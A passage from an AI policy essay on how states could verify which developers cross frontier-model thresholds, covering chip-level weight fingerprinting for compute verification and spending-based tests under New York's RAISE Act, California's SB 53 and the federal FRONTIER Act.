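Chips could also record the operations they perform. Some already count them, but an ordinary counter can't show which model the operations trained, and the chip's owner may be able to change the count.

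Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a way to address both problems. Each chip would record a digital fingerprint of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of its training, and an inspector would examine a sample of chips and check that their fingerprints matched the transcript. The inspector could also rerun short pieces of the training to confirm that the transcript was genuine. Each chip would need to record a fingerprint only rarely, because a large run uses so many chips that even a small sample should include some of them.

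With such a system, a state could prove from the hardware which model a chip had worked on, without relying on job names the developer chose. The system would also settle most disputes about utilization, but not which calculations the law counts. A chip's total would include repeated calculations along with all the others unless someone subtracted them.

This is the slowest of the reforms. Chipmakers would have to build in protections against tampering, and millions of chips without them would stay in use for years. California or New York could hardly set the design of a product sold worldwide, so the rule would have to come from the federal government or from an agreement among several countries. Customers would worry about security flaws and government surveillance. A retention rule would be a much cheaper way to establish whether any of a few companies had crossed the threshold.

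### Tests based on spending or company size

A legislature could also rely less on compute, or not at all. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating the company as a whole, with its spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. An attorney general could prove that spending from audited accounts and tax filings, with far less dispute over tokens or utilization.

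So far, spending tests have mostly been added on top of compute thresholds. The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 covered a developer only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Its main definition of a frontier model required both 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The state would have had to prove the developer's total spending, the model's operation count and the model's compute cost, which depends on the price of chip time. A run that cost $140 million at $2 per chip-hour would cost $91 million at $1.30, which would have put the same model outside the main definition.

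According to Fox-Sowell, the 2026 proposal known as RAISE Act 2.0 would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. The spending test is meant to reach well-funded companies that have little revenue because they have no products yet. Because the test still refers to frontier models, the state would have to prove compute as well as spending unless the bill also redefined that term.

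A test based on spending alone would solve the problem of proof, but would cover a different group of companies:

| Hypothetical developer | Spending over three years | Largest model | Covered by a $1 billion spending test? | Above the compute threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains many modest models | $1.5 billion | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Makes one large run | $600 million | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
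| Established leader | $9 billion | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The first developer may be a reason to prefer the spending test, since a model below the compute threshold can still be very capable. The second developer is a reason for caution, and the Institute for Law & AI still prefers compute thresholds to tests based only on a developer's characteristics. The statute would also need to say how to count spending when a company moves research into a separate affiliate or classifies engineers' salaries as product support.

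Congress may make this choice for the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would set duties that vary with developer size and require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If a federal definition of that kind became law and left SB 53 in force, California's Department of Technology would have to recommend aligning SB 53 with it wherever that was consistent with SB 53's purposes.
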